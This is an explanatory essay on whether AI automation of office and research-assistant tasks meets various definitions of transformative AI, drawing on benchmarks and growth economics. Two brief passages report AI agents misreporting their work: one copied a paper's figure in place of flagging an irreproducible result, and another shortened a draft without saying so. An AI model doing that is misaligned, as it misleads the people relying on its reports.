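# Does automating assistant and research-assistant work count as transformative AI?

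## Assistant work, automation and economic growth: the background

Transformative AI is AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, although writers set different thresholds for it. AI systems of late 2026 have a more modest-sounding role in offices and universities, where they handle much of the work that employers used to give to office assistants and research assistants, such as scheduling meetings, answering routine letters, cleaning data and writing code for statistical analysis. Whether automating that work amounts to transformative AI depends on how much the savings on individual tasks increase a country's output, the pace of discovery and the rate of economic growth.

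### Two jobs and their tasks

The two example workers here are an administrative assistant in a mid-sized company and a research assistant to an economist who studies household incomes. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists about thirty tasks under *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive* and twenty-two under *Social Science Research Assistants*. The two tables below give a mark to each of the main tasks that might fill a week.

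- *Unaided*: a system normally finishes the task without help, and a slip is cheap to notice and undo.
- *With checking*: the system does most of the work, but errors are frequent or costly enough that a person has to look at the result first.
- *No*: the task needs someone in the room, or someone who can answer for it.

No published test covers either job from end to end, so the marks are a judgement from partial evidence.

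| The office assistant's week | AI systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Search the web and company files for a fact or a document | unaided |
| Type up notes from a recorded meeting | unaided |
| File and label e-mail and electronic documents | unaided |
| Answer routine correspondence and telephone queries | with checking |
| Schedule and confirm appointments | with checking |
| Book travel and meeting rooms | with checking |
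| Fill in forms and expense reports | with checking |
| Keep payroll records, pay invoices, balance accounts | with checking |
| Greet visitors and deal with what they want | no |
| Open and hand round paper mail, give out supplies | no |
| Supervise and train other clerical staff | no |

| The research assistant's week | AI systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Re-run a documented analysis from complete data and code | unaided |
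| Clean or recode data by written rules | unaided |
| Make tables and graphs from finished results | unaided |
| Search for and summarise earlier studies | with checking |
| Prepare raw data where nobody has written the rules down | with checking |
| Choose and run statistical models | with checking |
| Draft reports, questionnaires and ethics paperwork | with checking |
| Schedule participants and follow them up | with checking |
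| Obtain participants' informed consent | no |
| Interview or test participants face to face | no |
| Supervise survey interviewers | no |

The most recent evidence on office work comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve AI models on 100 everyday assistant tasks in November 2026. The tasks came from personal life rather than offices, but they involved the same mixture of e-mails, calendars, receipts and out-of-date files. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts, but it passed all three attempts on only 48.8% of tasks. The second figure matters more to a manager who needs the expenses done correctly every week. Mistakes with money are a particular worry, since the models recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts at a task about reconciling freight bills.

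The strict grading, however, makes the models look less useful than they are. In one task the assistant had to find a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at. The models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, which would have satisfied a person who only wanted a restaurant. But only 152 attempts passed, because most of the others failed to name the files they based the choice on.

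AI models complete single-step office requests much more reliably than requests with several dependent steps. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that stay within one business function, such as finance or human resources. The median pass rate was 83.8% for one direct request, 71.8% where a later step needed the result of an earlier one, and 56.6% for more complex requests. The test mainly covered Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models working in Chinese, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven results in models that are now old. The best model completed eight of nine tasks about folders but only two of twelve that required changes to a calendar. Although 99.7% of its operations ran without a technical fault, it completed only 33.5% of the tasks, because an operation can run without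 a fault and still be applied to the wrong record.

The gap between doing parts of a task and finishing it grows as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 108 complete desktop workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its larger model finished 21.2% of the workflows but scored 53.3% when partial progress earned credit. Partly finished work is of little use to an employer if somebody has to work out where the system stopped.

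The evidence on research tasks is stronger where the instructions are complete. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and had them work with no human help. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, got 93.4% of 221 results right. It got every result right for 78.0% of the papers, so a whole paper still needs a check, though a single table can go through unaided. The agent was less reliable at identifying results that could not be reproduced when it also had the published paper, a weakness that matters for any assistant. When missing data made a result impossible to reproduce, it identified this every time without the paper but only 63.3% of the time with it, because it tended to copy the paper's number instead.

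Agents also have trouble when the rules for a task are unwritten. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) traces many of the agents' misses to data-preparation choices that the original study had not documented, such as how to treat people who gave no answer about their income. A human assistant would probably have asked, but each run made these choices in its own defensible way, and the resulting samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents.

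The newest models have improved quickly at less tidy research work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows such as analysing data and fitting models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Even at 65%, a model's work still needs a good deal of checking. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used several AI agents as research assistants, and their output had to pass fixed checks before it entered the results. The checks caught a wrongly calculated statistic and a draft that an agent had shortened without saying so.

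Deciding what to study lies mostly outside a research assistant's job, and AI systems are weaker at it. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests the choice between two plans at a turning point in a research project. GPT-6 Astra chose the better plan about 60 to 64% of the time, compared with 73.4% for human researchers who were new to the project and had an AI assistant available. Guessing would give 50%. Similarly, in economics and the social sciences, AI is well suited to literature search, data processing and coding, but establishing cause and effect and making value judgements remain much harder to automate, according to *AutoResearch AI* (2026).

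### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one unit of work, such as confirming an appointment. A job is the set of tasks an employer gives one person. An occupation is a category statisticians use to group similar jobs. According to O*NET OnLine, the United States had 1,944,000 jobs in the office assistant's occupation in 2024 and 40,600 in the research assistant's.

Automating one task therefore does not automate the whole job. If software takes over the filing, the office assistant still greets visitors and may gain the new task of checking what the software filed. Assistants also do much of their work away from the keyboard, and 79% of those who answered O*NET's survey have face-to-face discussions every day. Different occupations can also share the same tasks. O*NET OnLine's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants* includes conducting research and preparing statistical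 reports, so a system that does research assistance well also affects people who are not called researchers.

Counting automated tasks is difficult, partly because O*NET's descriptions are broad. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, criticises this breadth. For example, one entry for computer scientists covers almost any problem involving hardware or software. Epoch AI suggests splitting a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. By that test, "schedule appointments" is at least two tasks, because finding a free hour is much easier than deciding whose meeting should move. A claim that AI can do half the tasks in a job means little unless we know how the job was divided into tasks and how many hours each one takes.

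### Automation and augmentation

Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means a person still does the task, but faster or better with the machine's help. Epoch AI uses a scale from 0 to 5 to show the gradual steps from one to the other. At 2, the AI assists while the person mostly drives and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises and approves. The AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement only at 5. Most of the "with checking" tasks above fall between 2 and 4.

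Automating a task can also augment the job that contains it. A research assistant who no longer cleans data by hand has more time for interviews, and the economist may then ask for more of everything. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, puts this into a short equation:

*h = e × x*

Here *h* is the assistant's total hours on a project, *e* is the hours of routine work for each unit of scope, and *x* is the project's scope, meaning how many datasets and analyses it includes. AI lowers *e*, but when analysis takes less work, researchers are tempted to raise *x*. Suppose a study has four parts that take ten hours each, or 40 hours in total. If AI halves the time for each part, the assistant works 20 hours on the same study, but 50 if the economist expands it to ten parts. Fourie's data on economics working papers fit the second case better, because papers disclosing AI use credit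 more assistants than other papers by the same economist. However, the data cover the number of assistants credited rather than their hours, and they depend on what authors choose to disclose.

### Capability and deployment

Capability, or what a system can do in a test, usually runs well ahead of deployment, or what people use it for. Price explains little of the delay. Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt with GPT-6 Astra costs about $1.10, while the median office assistant in the United States earns $22.86 an hour. Checking the work costs more than the attempt itself. If a manager needs fifteen minutes to verify a task that a human assistant used to finish in twenty, most of the saving is lost, especially because a manager's time is expensive.

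Permission and habit are also obstacles. An AI system cannot pay invoices until someone gives it access to the bank account, and Liu and colleagues warn against using their test results to justify unsupervised work in live business systems. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a model in which firms at first underuse very capable AI because managers are slow to redesign workflows that never required so much problem-solving. Fourie finds that about one in six recent papers from institutional economics series discloses AI assistance, though the true share is probably higher because disclosure is voluntary.

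### Output, productivity and the labour share

Economists track how new technology affects a whole economy mainly through three numbers. One is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how GDP misses digital services that people use for free, so a free AI assistant can make life easier without its benefits showing up fully in the statistics.

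Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. If a company keeps the same staff and equipment and serves 5% more customers, its TFP has risen by about 5%. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists work it out as what remains after they subtract the contribution of extra inputs:

*TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in labour) − (capital share × growth in capital)*

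The labour share in this equation is the fraction of national income that workers receive, roughly three-fifths in many rich countries. Suppose the labour share is 0.6 and the capital share is 0.4, and that output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%. Labour then accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1.2, which leaves 1.2 for TFP.

Productivity, the share of income paid as wages, and GDP can move separately. Suppose a company replaces its office assistant with cheaper software and sells exactly as much as before. Its productivity rises because it uses fewer resources, and a smaller share of its income goes to wages. GDP need not change until the assistant finds other work or the company spends its savings on producing more.

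### A higher level or faster growth

A new technology can raise output once, or it can make output grow faster from then on. A simple example is an economy that produces 100 units a year and has no other source of growth.

| Years later | A single gain of 4% | 4% more every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 |
| 10 | 104 | 148 |
| 25 | 104 | 267 |
| 50 | 104 | 711 |

The single gain is worth having because the economy keeps the extra four units every year from then on. Economists call this a level gain. The right-hand column shows a growth gain, which is identical after one year but requires a new improvement every year on top of the earlier ones.

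Firms adopt a technology at different times, so a one-time gain can raise growth for years. If a gain of 4% takes a decade to spread, annual growth is about 0.4 percentage points higher for those ten years and then falls back. Someone who looked only at the fifth year could easily mistake this for a lasting acceleration.

An office assistant's work mostly helps a company produce this year's goods and services, while a research assistant's work helps find new knowledge, some of which may let people produce more in every later year.

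### Growth before and after the Industrial Revolution

The historical change behind the term "transformative" is a rise in the growth rate of world output. Estimates for the distant past are rough, but between about 1000 and 1700 world output probably grew by around 0.2% a year, mostly because the population grew rather than because people became richer. At that rate, output doubles in about 350 years. Over the past hundred years it has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in less than 25 years. The growth rate has therefore risen about fifteenfold, or between tenfold and twentyfold with other reasonable choices of dates. An economy growing at 3% a year adds the table's one-off gain of 4% in about sixteen months. The growth rate itself rose slowly, and was still only about 1% a year in the middle of the nineteenth century, decades after steam engines had entered British factories.

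## Definitions of transformative AI and the threshold each one sets

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he wanted a term for AI that would have an enormous effect on the world, whether or not it resembled a human mind. Other writers have since tied the term to a rate of economic or productivity growth, or to a share of human tasks. Today's office software already meets the loosest of their thresholds, while the strictest requires AI that can do every job in the economy.

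### Karnofsky's rough and detailed definitions

Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions.

- *Science*: AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
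- *Jobs*: AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than 50% of world wages, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
- *AI-centred technology*: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

A research assistant does only part of what the science description covers. If AI did all of the assistant's work, the economist would still have to choose the question, decide whether the evidence shows cause and effect, and answer for the conclusions. Karnofsky included the word "unaided" to clearly separate systems that meet the description from those of 2016. He did not expect scientists to stop doing research, and thought that people and AI together might make even faster progress than AI alone. If automated assistants let human scientists make discoveries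 so quickly that the economy changed as much as it did after 1800, that would satisfy his rough definition but not the science description, because no AI would have done a scientist's whole job.

Automating assistant work falls much further short of the jobs description. The United States has roughly 170 million jobs, and office assistants and social science research assistants hold just under 2 million of them, or about 1.2%. All office and administrative support occupations, including bookkeeping clerks and call-centre staff, make up roughly 12% of jobs and a smaller share of wages, because their pay is below average. The worldwide share of jobs is probably lower, since so many people work in farming, construction or shops. AI is cheap enough, at about a dollar per attempt at an everyday assistant task, but a person still needs to check the results of most of an assistant's tasks, so the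 AI is not doing those tasks unaided.

Whether AI meets a threshold can also depend on whether the threshold counts jobs or wages. A count of jobs gives a farm worker in India the same weight as a lawyer in New York, while a count of wages gives the lawyer many times more. AI is better at office work than at field work, so it would probably be able to do the work that earns half of the world's wages well before it could do most of the world's jobs.

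One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that makes surveillance far more powerful by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. Some of that labour is ordinary assistant work, such as transcribing calls, labelling documents and searching files. Karnofsky left open whether this would be transformative, because it would depend on how events played out. It would also depend on who used the software and for what, which can't be determined from a list of automated tasks.

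### What AI can do and what it changes

The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with "superintelligent AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Those terms describe an AI system's capabilities, whereas "transformative AI" describes its effects on the economy, state power and human well-being. Karnofsky therefore meant his term to be less restrictive. An AI that was better than people in only a few important areas of science could be transformative without being generally intelligent.

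The contrast describes Karnofsky's rough definition well, but the science and jobs descriptions in his detailed one are about capability. He accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do most jobs but the law required a licensed person to do them, it would meet the jobs description, yet the economy might hardly change. Conversely, a less capable system could have very large effects if every organisation rebuilt its work around it.

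Capability is easier to test early, while effects are more convincing evidence but may take decades to appear. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, similarly distinguishes the date when transformative AI is developed from the date when it transforms society. The group expects the delay to be shorter than for earlier technologies because people now adopt new products faster.

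Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, suggests a position between the two. He thinks the Industrial Revolution's eventual effect may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. On this view, AI could become transformative once its effects are locked in, even if growth statistics still look ordinary. But nobody in 1810 had a reliable way to know that the effect was guaranteed, and people looking for a locked-in transition today are in much the same position.

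### Electricity or the Industrial Revolution

Muehlhauser wrote his note because most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it. He attributed part of the confusion to the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change than the one Open Philanthropy meant. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and larger than those around the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers.

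*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) considers existing definitions too vague and proposes three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI permanently changes most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI does this and also changes the main measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the radical level corresponds to Karnofsky's rough definition, so two people who agree on all the facts about an AI system can still disagree about whether it is "transformative" because they are using different definitions.

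Three properties separate the levels:

- *Irreversibility*, which all three levels require. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it had.
- *Breadth*, or how many aspects of life the change affects.
- *Extremity*, or how large the change is for its time.

Automating assistant work fits the irreversibility criterion reasonably well, at least in the long run. A company that replaced its office assistant last month can hire another one. After twenty years, going back may be impractical because the company may have no managers who remember how to work with an assistant, no trained applicants, and ten times as many documents as a person could file.

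Breadth is harder to judge. Hospitals, schools, courts and factories all have clerical work, so automating it would reach nearly every sector. But it would mainly change what happens at work, whereas electricity also changed what people did at home and after dark. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest a pervasive rise in economic productivity as a key indicator of their middle level. They also name language-based interfaces, through which people could tell a computer what they want in ordinary words, as one plausible way to get there, and an AI office assistant fits that description. If such assistants spread through every sector and clearly raised productivity, they might well qualify at the level of electricity.

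Automating assistant and research-assistant work falls short on extremity. Even electricity did not by itself change the measures of human progress as the Industrial Revolution did, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology ever has. Such changes seem to come from clusters of technologies. Automated assistance could be part of a cluster, but the other technologies would have to come from elsewhere.

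Some other definitions are looser. Horowitz (2018), quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, defines transformative AI as AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The AI systems of 2026 easily meet this definition, since a single model can both answer letters and clean survey data. But the definition doesn't require AI to have any minimum effect, so we can infer very little about the economy from a system meeting it.

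### Thresholds for economic growth

Definitions based on growth replace "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" with a number. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) uses a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, from about 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%. This is proportionally similar to the rise in growth between the centuries before industrialisation and the twentieth century. Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so an AI system can qualify even if slow managers or restrictive laws limit its actual use. The definition therefore combines capability with effect.

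In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in under three years and grows about fourteenfold in a decade, whereas at 3% a year it grows by about a third in a decade. Explosive growth would be strong evidence of transformative AI, but AI could also transform the world without making people richer, for example through weapons or surveillance.

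Savings from automating office work cannot produce growth on this scale alone. To raise output by 30% in one year just by saving resources, automation would have to free about 23% of the economy's labour and capital. To sustain that growth, it would have to do the same again the next year, when the assistants' work had already been automated.

Economists have proposed a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define transformative AI in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. They expect this to come from new goods and production processes, new kinds of organisation, or a change in which resources are scarce, particularly if cognitive labour becomes much more abundant. Automated assistants make one kind of cognitive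 labour more abundant, but they meet this definition only if productivity growth rises by that much as a result.

A little arithmetic shows how this compares with explosive growth. If businesses expand their capital at the same rate as output, the equation for TFP growth simplifies to:

*output growth = (TFP growth ÷ labour share) + growth in labour*

If the labour share is 0.6, TFP grows by 1.2% a year and hours worked grow by 1% a year, output grows by 3% a year. The table shows what happens when only TFP growth changes.

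| TFP growth per year | Multiple of the starting rate | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1 | 3% |
| 3.6% | 3 | 7% |
| 6.0% | 5 | 11% |
| 17.4% | 14.5 | 30% |

An economy could therefore meet the TFP threshold but fall far short of explosive growth. Growth of 7% would still be extraordinary for a rich country and would double output in about ten years.

The TFP threshold needs a time span and a baseline. An economy coming out of a recession can have several times its usual TFP growth for a single year, so the definition makes sense only for sustained growth. The baseline matters because TFP in the United States grew much faster in the decades after 1945 than it has since the mid-2000s, so three times the recent average may be little more than a return to the post-war rate.

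Even with a generous baseline, automating office support would not raise productivity enough to meet the threshold. Ten years of TFP growth at 3.6% instead of 1.2% would leave productivity about 26% higher than at the slower rate. To save that much, automation would have to replace work that takes up about a fifth of the economy's resources, and office support takes up far less. Automating research assistance could add new improvements every year by speeding up discovery. Whether these would be enough depends on how much the rest of the research process limits the speedup.

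TFP can also miss the kind of growth that full automation might bring. If robots did all the work, including building more robots, doubling the robots and everything they use would double output but leave output per unit of input unchanged. Output could then grow very fast with no measured TFP growth. A TFP threshold therefore works best while people still do much of the work. Like every threshold based on GDP, it also misses benefits that people receive for free.

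Growth definitions have the clear advantage of including speed. Recent descriptions of transformative AI put more weight on speed than Karnofsky did in 2016. *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) describes economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution but with far greater speed and scope. In July 2026, economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement called "We Must Act Now" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Its signatories believe that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time (Forbes, 2026). The Industrial Revolution took well over a century, so people would experience a transformation of the same size very differently if it happened within twenty years.

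### Thresholds for the share of tasks

Another way to set a threshold is by the share of work that AI can do. The investor Vinod Khosla has forecast that AI will be able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, which can serve as a threshold. If all jobs and tasks were the same size, this would be 64% of all work. Convergence Analysis notes that surveys of experts and the public often ask when AI will be as good as people at some share of tasks between 80% and 100%. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whom the group also cites, suggests that AI would have revolutionised society once automation is nearly complete.

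Neither of the two example jobs reaches 80% yet. The office assistant's week has eleven main tasks, of which AI systems of late 2026 do three unaided and another five with checking. The research assistant's week divides the same way. Measured by number of tasks rather than hours, AI does 27% of each job if only unaided work counts, and 73% if checked work counts too. Even if both jobs reached 100%, they would be only two occupations among hundreds.

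The strictest threshold is full automation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as a set of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They describe three stages. In the first, which they call non-transformative, people use AI as a tool. In the second, machines fully take over some essential tasks, but people are still needed for others. Transformative AI arrives in the third, when machines can do all the essential tasks alone. Automated assistance, however well it works, belongs to the first two stages.

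They express the difference with an equation for the total cognitive work available to the economy:

*S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)*

Here *S* is total cognitive work, *H* is the human contribution, *AI* is the machine contribution, and *β* sets the weight given to each. The important parameter is *ω*, which describes how well AI can substitute for people. If *ω* is below zero, the work requires both humans and AI, and if it is between zero and one, AI can do the work alone.

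For example, suppose people and AI have equal weight and each contribute one unit, so total cognitive work is also one unit. The AI contribution then rises to 100 units while the human contribution stays the same. With *ω* at −1, where the work still needs people, total cognitive work rises only to about 1.98, and no amount of extra AI could take it past 2. With *ω* at 1, where AI can do the work without people, the total rises to 50.5 and keeps growing as AI is added.

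This explains why some economists reserve the term for full automation, but the threshold is too strict to match the historical comparison. The Industrial Revolution was transformative even though steam engines never did every valuable task. An AI that did 90% of the world's work and tripled the growth rate would not be transformative by this definition. Growiec and colleagues nonetheless quote Karnofsky's rough definition alongside their own. Agrawal and colleagues also set a very high capability standard in their conference volume, although the same three economists use the TFP threshold in their research agenda. In the volume, they describe transformative AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase they borrow from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He means millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work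 10 to 100 times faster. Excellent office assistants would not meet this standard, even if there were a million of them.

### The set of tasks changes

A threshold based on the share of tasks automated has a deeper problem, because the tasks themselves change. In 1800, most American workers farmed, spending their days ploughing, reaping, threshing and carrying. Machines now do nearly all of that work, and fewer than 2% of American workers farm. If someone in 1800 had defined transformative technology as machines that could do 80% of existing tasks, machines would have passed that threshold long ago. But people kept working. They moved into factories, shops and offices and took up tasks that hardly anyone did in 1800, including most of what an office assistant does.

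The automation of farm and craft work was a large part of the Industrial Revolution, so one could reply that the example supports the threshold. But that automation happened over such a long time that output never grew explosively. If machines automate 1% of the remaining tasks on a fixed list each year, they will take about 160 years to automate 80% of the original list. At 10% a year, they will take about 15 years. Both cases meet the same threshold, but at the slower rate most people could finish their careers before their own tasks disappeared, while at the faster rate many would have to change occupation more than once.

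The share of tasks automated is informative only with a fixed list of tasks and a time period. Karnofsky fixed the list to the tasks that people did in 2016. This keeps the threshold from moving, but the list becomes less relevant as new kinds of work appear. A threshold of full automation does not need a fixed list, because machines that can do every valuable task can also do the new ones, which leaves displaced workers with no new tasks to move into.

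A high percentage of automated tasks is hard to interpret for assistant work because the list of tasks changes. AI could take over nine-tenths of what office assistants did in 2020 while employers gave the remaining assistants new duties, such as checking AI output and handling unusual cases. The occupation would then look almost fully automated when measured against the 2020 list, but much less so against the new one.

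### How the thresholds compare

The table shows whether automating assistant work alone counts as transformative AI. "Alone" means that AI takes over office-assistant and research-assistant tasks while everything else improves at its usual pace.

| Definition | Quantity measured | Threshold | Could assistant automation alone reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Range of tasks an AI system can do | More than one narrow task, less than superintelligence | Yes, AI systems already have |
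| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow level | Irreversible change in one area | Comparable to nuclear weapons in warfare | Possibly, in office work |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Irreversible change across society | Comparable to electricity | Possibly, if productivity rises in most sectors |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | Main measures of human progress | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not through office work; only if research assistance greatly speeds up discovery |
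| Karnofsky, rough definition | Size of the transition | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not through office work; only if research assistance greatly speeds up discovery |
| Karnofsky, science | Scientific work AI can do | All of it, unaided, for a transforming technology | No |
| Karnofsky, jobs | Share of 2016 jobs or wages | Most full-time jobs or over 50% of wages, unaided and at similar cost | No |
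| Karnofsky, AI-centred technology | Main cause of the transition | Surveillance, weapons or similar AI technology | Only if clerical AI made surveillance vastly more powerful |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth | 3 to 5 times the historical average | Not through office savings; uncertain through research |
| Cotra | Growth of world output if people use the AI wherever it pays | Ten times faster, or 20 to 30% a year | Not through office savings; very unlikely through research |
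| Davidson (explosive growth) | Growth of world output | At least 30% a year | Not through office savings; very unlikely through research |
| Khosla's figure | Share of tasks across jobs | 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | No |
| Growiec and colleagues | Share of valuable tasks | All of them, done better than people can | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues, conference volume | Cognitive ability and speed | Genius level in virtually every field | No |

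## Adding up the savings from automated tasks

If AI halves the cost of scheduling meetings, the effect on the whole economy depends on how much is spent on scheduling. Economists have a standard way to add up such savings, but their estimates for AI still range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year because they disagree about the inputs.

### Hulten's theorem

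The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, the gain in TFP is roughly the cost share of each task multiplied by the saving on it, added up over all tasks:

*TFP gain ≈ (cost share of task 1 × saving on task 1) + (cost share of task 2 × saving on task 2) + …*

Suppose an economy spends $100 on labour and capital, $2 of it on scheduling, and new software cuts the cost of scheduling by a tenth. The same appointments now cost $1.80, which frees 20 cents' worth of labour. In a competitive market, employers pay workers about what their extra output is worth, so the freed labour can produce about 20 cents' worth of other things. Output rises by 0.2%, which is 2% × 10%.

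Firms would also respond to cheaper scheduling, perhaps by holding more meetings. We can ignore this if the price drop is small, because the extra meetings were not quite worth holding at the old price and so are worth little more than they cost at the new one. If firms kept spending $2 on scheduling and got more of it, the gain would be 0.21% instead of 0.2%.

The theorem also assumes that prices reflect costs and that freed workers find other work at about their old pay. An assistant who is unemployed for a year produces nothing for the market, which delays part of the gain.

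### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known application to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated as a draft in 2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplies four inputs.

- *Exposed tasks: 19.9% of GDP.* This comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who looked for tasks that language models could make significantly faster.
- *Share of exposed tasks where using AI will be profitable within ten years: 23%.* This comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, or software that interprets images.
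- *Saving in labour costs: 27%.* This is the average of a 40% gain for analysts, found by Noy and Zhang, and a 14% gain in customer service, found by Brynjolfsson and co-authors.
- *Labour's share of the cost of these tasks: 57%.* The rest is the cost of capital, which the estimate leaves unchanged.

The first two inputs mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. The other two mean that it cuts the total cost of those tasks by about 15%. The whole sum is:

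*0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007*

TFP would therefore be about 0.7% higher after ten years, which adds 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. The published estimate is slightly lower, at about 0.06 points a year according to *AI Economics* (2026). Acemoglu suspects even this is too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, whereas many of the remaining tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for this, he puts the ten-year gain below 0.55% in his draft.

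The 23% is the hardest input to defend for office work. It is based on the cost of installing image-recognition systems at the prices of the time, while in late 2026 an AI system can attempt an everyday assistant task for about a dollar. If using AI were profitable for every exposed task, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of 3.1% over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year. That is more than four times his estimate but would still be hard to notice in a country's growth figures.

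The 27% also comes from tools that helped people work. The systems of late 2026 can do some tasks unaided, which could save more time, but the time people spend checking the other tasks reduces the saving.

### Higher estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula and arrive at a total almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | How many times larger |
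|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of these where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 |

Exposure makes the largest difference. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than at individual tasks. The support for using this figure is rather weak, because the study doesn't measure shares of GDP and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar.

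Aghion and Bunel have a better case for raising the second input, the share of exposed tasks for which AI would be profitable. Acemoglu's estimate of 23% assumes that the cost of AI stays constant for a decade, but the cost of computing had recently been falling by about 22% a year. At that rate, Svanberg and colleagues' figures imply that AI would be profitable for about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. For the saving in labour costs, Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. Their ranges for the first three inputs produce a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year.

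When Acemoglu's draft appeared, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title as the draft, remarked that 0.71 points would have been a plausible gain for a single year. Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is almost exactly 0.71 points a year.

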